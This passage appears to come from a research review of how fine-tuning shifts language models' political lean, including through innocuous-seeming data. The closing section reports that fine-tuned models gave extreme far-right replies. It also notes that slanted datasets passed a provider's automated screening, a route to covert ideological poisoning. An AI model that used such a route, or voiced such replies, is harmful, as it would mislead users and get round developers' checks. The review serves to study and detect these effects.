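Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, got a different result from a sentence-completion test, which gave the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B the openings of 84 sentences, most on political, historical or scientific topics. The base model often continued in a partisan voice, but not always for the same party. It wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege" and that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people". The post-trained model described the issue or listed arguments from several sides. Tam judged all its political answers to be balanced.

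Tam argues that other studies may find a left lean because they force a model to agree or disagree. A post-trained model that would normally describe both sides has to pick one, and its choices happen to count as left-wing. This can't be the whole explanation, because Faulborn and colleagues also found a left lean in mostly free-text answers.

A model that writes balanced text can still have its partisan knowledge. Tam used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity, trained to tell Democratic from Republican tweets by members of Congress. Along the direction that separates the parties, the 84 prompts spanned a range more than four times as wide in the base model as in the post-trained one. The probe came from the post-trained model, so the base model's scores can't be read as left or right.

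In a second experiment, Tam strengthened activity linked to one party's rhetoric while the models were writing. The base model praised or mocked diversity programmes depending on which party's rhetoric was strengthened, while the post-trained model stayed balanced. But earlier work had reversed the post-trained model's stance by pushing its activity along the overall party direction. Tam concludes that post-training disconnected partisan knowledge from the model's writing without deleting it. If so, a small amount of partisan fine-tuning may be enough to reconnect it, though the evidence comes from one small model.

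### Training a model to take a side

In 2023, Feng and colleagues shifted language models' political leanings by pre-training them on partisan text, and measured the change with the Political Compass Test. The training also made the models worse at other tasks, such as detecting misinformation, according to *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025). Several of the models were an older type not designed for conversation.

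Later studies fine-tuned chat-style models. Rozado made a left-wing, a right-wing and a "depolarising" version of GPT-3.5. Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024), in *PoliTune*, made left-wing and right-wing versions of two open models. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025), in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, aimed for five positions, from progressive left to conservative right.

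| Study | Starting models | Training data | Tests | Reported shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rozado | GPT-3.5 | 34,434 left-wing, 31,848 right-wing and 14,293 depolarising texts | 11 quizzes | Each version moved to its target area (charts only) |
| Agiza and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B | 11,000 left-wing and 9,000 right-wing examples based on social media posts | Political Compass, GPT-4's ratings of free text | Towards the intended side (charts only) |
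| Paschalides and colleagues | Phi-2, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | 2,093 to 6,843 questions and answers per position, plus other exercises | Quizzes, ranking of statements, simulated support for bills | On the Political Compass economic axis, the gap between progressive and centrist versions was 7.4 points, against 2.4 with prompting alone |

A few thousand to a few tens of thousands of examples were therefore enough to change a model's quiz results. Rozado's examples came from magazines such as *The New Yorker* and *National Review*, from books by political writers, and from answers that GPT-3.5 itself had written in the desired style. The depolarising version, which learned to combine arguments from both sides, scored closer to the centre than the other two.

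The main evidence of a change in Rozado's three versions comes from quizzes. Rozado's later count of partisan phrases suggests a smaller change, at least for a right-wing chatbot. Quiz results can also reflect a change in a model's willingness to answer. Wachter and colleagues' partisan versions of GPT-3.5 took positions that the original mostly declined to take.

In Agiza and colleagues' experiment, unstructured partisan text was an inefficient way to move a model on the Political Compass. Instructions paired with partisan answers worked better, as did sets of 2,300 to 2,800 examples that each paired a preferred answer with one from the opposing side. One reason may be that the Political Compass is a series of questions, so a model trained on questions and answers has practised the task.

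GPT-4 also rated the models' free-text answers to a few direct prompts, such as what they thought of Donald Trump. These ratings moved in the intended direction too, so the evidence doesn't come only from a quiz. But opinions about party leaders are the easiest part of a partisan identity to imitate.

A quiz can misread a fine-tuned model. In one published example, a version of Llama 3 strongly agreed that controlling inflation matters more than controlling unemployment, a view usually associated with the economic right. It gave stagnant wages and the need for a more equitable economy as its reasons, but the Political Compass would record only the agreement.

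### Five positions instead of two

Paschalides and colleagues took their training material from public statements by 447 U.S. politicians. They placed each politician on a scale from 0 (progressive) to 1 (conservative) based on which members of Congress had sponsored one another's bills, then divided the scale into five groups. GPT-4o rewrote the statements as personal opinions and added questions to go with them.

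Fine-tuning separated distant political positions much better than neighbouring ones. On the Political Compass economic axis, the progressive and left-wing versions differed by 1.0 point, and the right-wing and conservative versions by 1.9. Neither difference was statistically significant. When the two left-leaning versions of Mistral ranked the same sets of five statements, their rankings correlated at 0.70.

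The researchers also asked the models whether they would co-sponsor 1,000 real bills and placed the models on the same scale as the politicians. This is closer to political behaviour than a quiz is, and it gave a different result. The table compares the fine-tuned models with the original models given only an instruction to adopt the position.

| Model | Instruction only: progressive to conservative | Fine-tuned: progressive to conservative |
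|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.15 to 0.87 | 0.24 to 0.88 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 to 0.88 | 0.23 to 0.79 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.11 to 0.87 | 0.26 to 0.79 |

Paschalides and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning represents ideologies better than prompting does. But in the bill test, prompting alone put the extremes further apart than fine-tuning did for all three models. The fine-tuned progressive and left-wing versions of Llama scored almost the same, at 0.26 and 0.28. Fine-tuning brought some of the other positions closer to real politicians' scores.

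The prompt also named the party of each bill's sponsor. A model told to be progressive could do well by supporting Democrats' bills regardless of their content, which may be why the instruction worked so well. Fine-tuning had a large effect on the quizzes but not on this task, and neither test gives much support to the claim that a model can learn five distinct ideologies.

### Why training on one topic moves others

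Fine-tuning a model on partisan answers about one topic can shift its answers on other topics. Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that training a model on right-leaning answers about race, for example, also moved its answers about the economy to the right. Their dataset, IdeoINST, has about 6,000 questions on six topics, and each question has a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's position on topic *t* is the sum of a general lean *g*, which affects every topic, and a part $u_t$ that affects only that topic:

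$$s_t=g+u_t.$$

A small increase in *g* moves $s_{\text{race}}$ toward the target as much as the same increase in $u_{\text{race}}$, so ordinary training on race raises both equally. If the position on race has to move by 1.0, *g* and $u_{\text{race}}$ each move by 0.5, and the position on every other topic also moves by 0.5. If the researcher holds *g* fixed, $u_{\text{race}}$ moves by the full 1.0 and the positions on other topics stay the same.

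People who hold one left-wing opinion tend to hold others, so learning to infer a writer's overall politics helps a language model predict the next words. Fine-tuning on one topic then works partly by giving the model evidence about what kind of person is speaking.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for the two parts inside four small Llama and Qwen models. They trained a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of each model on each of the six topics, then compared the activity of individual neurons, the units that make up the network, as the two versions processed the same text. They classified neurons with large differences on all six topics as general political neurons. These made up about 4.35% of the neurons examined, and another 0.65% were specific to particular topics.

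To test whether these neurons affect what a model writes, the researchers copied their activity from a right-leaning version of the model into the original. Copying the general neurons' activity moved the original model's answers to the right across all topics, while copying the activity of neurons for one topic moved its answers mainly on that topic.

They also repeated the right-leaning training with the general neurons frozen, so that training couldn't change them. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's typical shift on the topics outside the training data. Positions run from −1 (every answer left-leaning) to 1 (every answer right-leaning).

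| Training topic | Ordinary fine-tuning | General neurons frozen | Random neurons frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Race | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Economy | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Immigration | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Science | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

A shift of 0.63 means that roughly three in ten answers on the other topics changed from left to right. Freezing the general neurons reduced the average shift by 0.21, or a third. Zhang and colleagues call this a reduction of about 20%, which corresponds to the 0.21-point drop on the scale. Freezing the same number of random neurons didn't help, so the reduction depends on which neurons are frozen.

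In the simple model, freezing the general part removes the spread completely. In the experiment, two-thirds of the spread remained, and almost all of it remained after training on science. The general lean must therefore also depend on parts of the network that the method didn't identify. Freezing more neurons didn't solve this, because the spread increased again when the researchers froze the top 25%.

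Some of the spread may occur because the topics overlap. The crime section of IdeoINST includes a question about whether the criminal justice system treats black people less fairly than white people, which is also a question about race. A model that learns a right-leaning answer to it has been trained directly on both topics.

The test also encourages the models to take sides. Its prompt asks for an answer "reflecting a leaning perspective", and the model judge can label the answer only as left or right. Zhang and colleagues still used a similar prompt when they repeated the neuron-copying test with statements from the Political Compass Test and another online quiz. Their results show which side a model takes when told to take one, but not how far training on one topic would change its answers to ordinary questions about another, where it could also describe both sides.

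## Political shifts after training on non-political data

Companies that fine-tune a chatbot mostly train it on ordinary material, such as financial advice or workplace policy. Even training with no political aim can affect a model's lean, as Fulay and colleagues found when they trained reward models to prefer true statements. Two later studies of chat models seem to disagree about this effect. One found that almost any training changes a model's score on a popular quiz, which suggests that the quiz is unstable. The other found shifts in a direction that the researchers could predict from the slant of the training text.

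### Quiz scores after neutral training

Kamal and colleagues fine-tuned four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. For each of four tasks, they used one neutral and one political dataset.

| Task | Neutral text | Political text |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Film reviews | News articles labelled left, right or centre |
| Conversation | General conversations | U.S. voters' conversations with language models about politics |
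| Question answering | Mathematics problems | Political questions and answers |
| Summarising | Scientific papers | News about politics |

Kamal and colleagues gave the Political Compass Test to the original models and the 32 trained versions, using ten wordings of the instruction and eight combinations of software settings. This produced 2,693 complete results. A trained version's score differed significantly from the original's in about four-fifths of comparisons after neutral training and three-quarters after political training. On the 8 Values quiz, the figures were 70% after neutral training and 81% after political training. They conclude that the content of the training text made no difference. They doubt that the quizzes are valid tests of a model, since people don't change their politics after reading mathematical formulae.

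The significant changes varied in size and direction. Mistral 7B's economic score moved by 4.28 points after training on scientific papers, but by only 2.36 after training on political news. The two kinds of conversation moved Llama 3 8B's social score in opposite directions, by 0.77 and 1.48 points. In most comparisons, the neutral and political versions differed significantly from each other, so the content mattered. But the researchers hadn't chosen the political text for its slant, so they had no predicted direction to test.

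Each trained version took the quiz up to 80 times but came from a single training run. The results show that that copy differs from the original, but a second copy trained on the same text might have shifted differently. The researchers trained three copies of each model on the scientific papers but compared only the quality of their summaries. One standard score for Falcon's summaries ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 across copies.

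The training may also have changed how the models answer, apart from any change in their politics. A model trained on film reviews learns to label a text as positive or negative, which resembles agreeing or disagreeing with a statement. Some trained versions couldn't respond to some of the statements, and the researchers discarded the incomplete quizzes.

### Opposed answers to the same questions

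In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on datasets of 50 to 200 examples. For the main comparison, a Claude model produced three datasets by answering 200 economics questions from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced perspective. All three are written in dry academic prose and avoid mentioning parties and politicians. On the best tax base, for example, the right-leaning answer prefers taxing consumption, while the left-leaning one argues for taxing capital gains and wealth.

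The trained versions then answered open questions on other subjects. A model judge, also GPT-4.1, scored each reply from 0 (strongly right-leaning) to 1 (strongly left-leaning). The shift on prompt *p* in subject area *k* is the mean score after training minus the mean score before:

$$\Delta_k(p)=\bar{s}^{\,\text{after}}_{k}(p)-\bar{s}^{\,\text{before}}_{k}(p).$$

The bars are averages over repeated replies to the same prompt. A negative shift is a move to the right. The researchers averaged the shifts over prompts and areas.

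| Training data | Examples | Mean shift |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.186 |
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.168 |
| Right-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | −0.135 |
| Left-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | +0.131 |
| Workplace (HR) advice | 50 | +0.152 |

Training on the workplace advice had 90% of the effect of training on left-leaning economics, with a quarter as many examples. But the advice was partly political, since its answers defend employees' chosen pronouns and treat women's higher rate of leaving as a systemic problem.

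The music datasets are a better test of non-political text. They contain 100 short questions about musical taste, such as whether the model prefers country or hip-hop. The answers in one version consistently favor country, and those in the other favor pop, indie and hip-hop. The model trained on the country version moved right by an average of 0.22 over ten subject areas, and the model trained on the other version moved left by 0.15. Models trained on the economics versions each moved by about 0.20 on the same ten areas. Models from six companies, which were not shown the researchers' left and right labels, agreed with 92% of them for the music answers and some other test material. Models therefore commonly learn an association between country music and conservatism, although no human raters checked it.

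Graham and colleagues call the range of affected subjects the breadth of the shift. Both economics versions moved significantly in all ten areas. The right-leaning version moved most on criminal justice (−0.32) and least on cultural taste (−0.13). On everyday matters such as shopping and food, both versions moved about 0.13 on average. On control questions about hobbies and games, the right-leaning version moved by −0.02 and the left-leaning one by +0.05. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* also reports that shifts after training on liberal or conservative conversations shrink as questions get further from the training topic.

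The general political neurons that Zhang and colleagues identified are one possible mechanism for these shifts, but some of the effect may come from a simple association between words. When asked to choose a physical direction, such as which way to turn at a fork, the left-trained versions chose right less often than the original model did. Graham and colleagues suspect word association because choices between east and west didn't change.

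### Five examples in a prompt

Few-shot prompting puts examples in the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. Graham and colleagues gave the original GPT-4.1 five of the training examples and told it to keep the same perspective on all topics. They repeated this with five random selections of examples. The extra shift from fine-tuning is what they call amplification:

$$A_k=\Delta_k^{\text{fine-tuned}}-\Delta_k^{\text{prompted}}.$$

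| Examples | Economics, prompted | Economics, fine-tuned | Ten other areas, prompted | Ten other areas, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | +0.17 | +0.24 | +0.15 | +0.20 |
| Right-leaning | −0.21 | −0.26 | −0.01 | −0.20 |

On economics, prompting produced most of the shift in both directions. On other subjects, it produced about three-quarters of the shift to the left and almost none of the shift to the right. On criminal justice, prompting with the right-leaning examples moved the model 0.11 to the left, while fine-tuning on them moved it 0.31 to the right.

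Graham and colleagues recommend prompting as a low-compute way to preview which way fine-tuning will move a model. This would have worked for the left-leaning data but given false reassurance about the right-leaning data. The prompt contained five examples, while fine-tuning went through 200 examples four times, so some of the amplification could come from that difference in quantity.

### Balanced answers also moved the models

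Training on the balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1 to the right by an average of 0.05, with a significant shift in all ten areas. Graham and colleagues take this to mean that balanced economics is right-leaning relative to GPT-4.1. A simpler explanation is that the model learned to present both sides. GPT-4.1 started at 0.58, left of the judge's midpoint, so more balanced replies would move its score to the right.

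The same thing happened with Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google.

| Gemma 3 12B | Mean score | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.582 | |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.543 | −0.039 |
| Balanced economics | 0.521 | −0.060 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.668 | +0.087 |

Training on the balanced answers moved Gemma further right than training on the right-leaning ones did, and left it close to the midpoint. A researcher who tested only the right-leaning answers would have attributed the shift to their slant, even though balanced answers also produce it.

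Gemma shifted much less than GPT-4.1. Its shift after training on right-leaning economics was about a fifth as large, and the workplace advice moved it by only 0.046. The training method, rather than the model, may explain the difference, since the researchers trained Gemma by adding a small set of parameters. When they halved the size of that addition, the shift from right-leaning economics shrank from −0.039 to −0.020.

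### The same models on different tests

Graham and colleagues also gave the GPT-4.1 versions four tests that don't need a model judge. In one, the models had to choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each of 159 questions. The others were OpinionQA, the Political Compass Test and the Wahl-O-Mat, Germany's voting-advice quiz. The table includes the judge's scores on the ten areas for comparison.

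| Test | Original | Right-leaning economics | Balanced economics | Left-leaning economics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score (0 right, 1 left) | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Left-leaning choices | 70% | 42% | 59% | 86% |
| OpinionQA, Democratic minus Republican alignment | +0.047 | +0.008 | +0.034 | +0.072 |
| Political Compass, economic axis | −8.38 | −4.00 | −3.50 | −10.00 |
| Wahl-O-Mat, closest party | Greens | Greens | Greens | The Left |

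The OpinionQA score moved from about +0.05 to +0.01 or +0.07, while shifts on the judge's scale reached nearly 0.2. The sizes of these shifts aren't directly comparable because the two scales have different ranges. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans answer "yes" to a question. A model that matches the Democrats' answers exactly has an alignment of 1 with them and 0.9 with Republicans, so it scores +0.1. No model can score higher on that question, because the score can't exceed the distance between the two parties' own answers.

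Many of the 1,506 OpinionQA questions don't divide the parties much, and they dilute the average. On the 2020 survey about guns, the left-trained version scored +0.21 and the right-trained one −0.03. On automation, both scored +0.01. Overall, training on right-leaning economics removed more than four-fifths of GPT-4.1's original lean towards Democrats.

An effect size therefore needs a reference point, such as the original model's lean or the gap between the parties. The right-trained version's final position also depends on the test. The judge rates it right of centre, but it matches both parties about equally on OpinionQA and agrees more with Germany's Greens than with any other party. All the tests show a move to the right, but only some would support calling the model right-wing.

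The Political Compass also distorts measured shifts because its scale ends at −10. GPT-4.1 started so close to that end that left-leaning training could move it by only 1.62 points.

Which training had the larger effect depends on the test. The researchers rewrote the right-leaning economics answers in a friendlier chatbot style and trained another version of the model on them. This version shifted less than the academic version by the judge's scores (−0.13 against −0.20), but more on every test without a judge. It chose the left-leaning answer only 33% of the time, scored +1.38 on the economic axis of the Political Compass, and came closest to Germany's pro-market FDP. The judge's scores may partly reflect the tone of the replies.

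Measuring the change in score from before to after training cancels out a test's bias only if training doesn't change that bias. But the original forced-choice test always listed the right-leaning answer first, and training on right-leaning economics strengthened GPT-4.1's preference for whichever answer came first.

| Left-leaning choices | Original | Right-leaning economics | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
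| Right-leaning answer listed first | 61% | 23% | −38 points |
| Left-leaning answer listed first | 78% | 62% | −16 points |
| Average | 70% | 42% | −27 points |

With only the original order, the researchers would have overstated the shift by about 40%.

### Designing a before-and-after test

The two studies are compatible if training has two effects. Let *c* be the shift that a kind of training causes whatever the slant of the text, and let $d_L$ and $d_R$ be the additional shifts from left-leaning and right-leaning content. Then

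$$\Delta_{\text{left}}=c+d_L,\qquad \Delta_{\text{right}}=c-d_R,\qquad \Delta_{\text{left}}-\Delta_{\text{right}}=d_L+d_R.$$

Kamal and colleagues found that *c* can be large on a quiz. Graham and colleagues could measure the effect of slant because the gap between two opposed versions doesn't depend on *c*.

| Part of the test | Mistake it rules out | Kamal and colleagues | Graham and colleagues |
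|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed training sets | Crediting the text's slant with a shift that any such text causes | no | yes |
| Neutral training set | Assuming that training without a slant has no effect | yes | yes |
| Unrelated control questions | Mistaking a general change in style or scoring for a political one | no | yes |
| Repeated training runs | Mistaking one run's chance result for an effect of the data | not for quiz scores | no |
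| Several answer formats | Mistaking a new habit of choosing options for a new opinion | two similar quizzes | yes |
| Scoring without a model judge | Mistaking the judge's own slant or taste for a change in the model | yes | yes |

Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one version of a Qwen model to name favourite teams from coastal U.S. states and another to name teams from the South, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both versions' political answers changed substantially, but in much the same way. For instance, both became more supportive of gun rights, which could have been mistaken for a conservative shift if Terry had trained only the Southern version. Terry suggests that the training may have simply taught the model to express opinions, or made it less coherent.

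Training on a neutral set gives an estimate of *c*, but balanced economics answers have their own style. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) used a stricter control in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuning a model on its own answers to the training questions. The resulting model complied with harmful requests much less often than one trained on other people's answers. The new text was therefore the main cause of the harm, rather than the training process itself. Neither study of political lean included this control.

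More answers from one trained model can't replace more training runs. If the result varies by $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ between runs and by $\sigma_{\text{ans}}$ between answers, then with *R* runs and *n* answers from each, the variance of the average score after training is

$$\text{Var}=\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{ans}}^2}{Rn}.$$

With only one training run, asking more questions does not change the first term. In the most extreme case that Fraser and colleagues found, changing only the random seed moved a model's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 73% to 82%. The variation was smaller in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026), which measured bias between social groups. The standard deviations across three runs were 0.013 and 0.024, while results for the two training sets differed by 0.38.

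Variation of either size is unlikely to reverse the order of the two economics versions of GPT-4.1, which are 0.35 apart. But the claim that workplace advice has 90% of the effect of left-leaning economics depends on a difference of 0.016, which another run could erase or reverse. Gemma's shift of −0.039 is uncertain for the same reason.

Researchers have little time left to repeat the GPT-4.1 experiment because OpenAI is changing access to its fine-tuning service, as it told developers in May 2026. According to a company email quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing active customers can start new training jobs only until January 6, 2027. Researchers can still repeat the Gemma experiment because the model's weights are public.

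A test needs both free-text replies and fixed answer options, since the answer format alone changed Political Compass scores in *Navigating the digital spectrum*. Free-text replies usually need a judge to score them. Judges from three other model families agreed with GPT-4.1 on the direction of at least 97% of the significant shifts that Graham and colleagues found. The judges disagreed on size, with estimates of the shift from left-leaning economics ranging from +0.15 to +0.24.

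### Adding generic data

Graham and colleagues tried to reduce the shifts by mixing the 200 economics examples with 200 ordinary questions about programming, productivity and similar tasks. The original GPT-4.1 had written the answers to the ordinary questions, so this half of the data trained the model to keep answering as it had before.

Mixing in generic data halved the shift caused by training on left-leaning economics, from +0.20 to +0.10, though all ten areas still moved significantly. The shift caused by training on right-leaning economics fell from −0.20 to −0.02, with significant changes only on the environment and science. The researchers suggest that the effect of the right-leaning training weakened more because that training works against GPT-4.1's existing left lean. They tried only one ratio, so a larger share of generic data might reduce the left shift further.

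### Risks and untested cases

A company could unintentionally give its HR assistant a political lean through fine-tuning, and would not notice if it tested the assistant only on HR questions. Fine-tuning can also bring out extreme views. On 85 prompts designed to draw out far-right opinions, the judge gave the original GPT-4.1 an average extremity score of 0.09 out of 1. The version trained on right-leaning economics scored 0.28, and the one trained to prefer country music scored 0.65. Some versions endorsed false claims about race and intelligence. Because the prompts were leading, the scores don't show how often such replies would appear in ordinary use.

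Someone could also cause a shift like this on purpose. All the datasets passed OpenAI's automated screening, so a developer or a fine-tuning service can't rely on checks of the training data alone. Testing the finished model on unrelated subjects would have revealed the shifts in this study.

Graham and colleagues used only ordinary supervised fine-tuning, on a few kinds of model that don't reason before answering, so the evidence doesn't cover reasoning models or reinforcement learning. They also chose the subject areas by hand and could have missed shifts in other areas. After adding the generic data, they repeated the test for far-right views but not the test for far-left views, even though only the left shift persisted.
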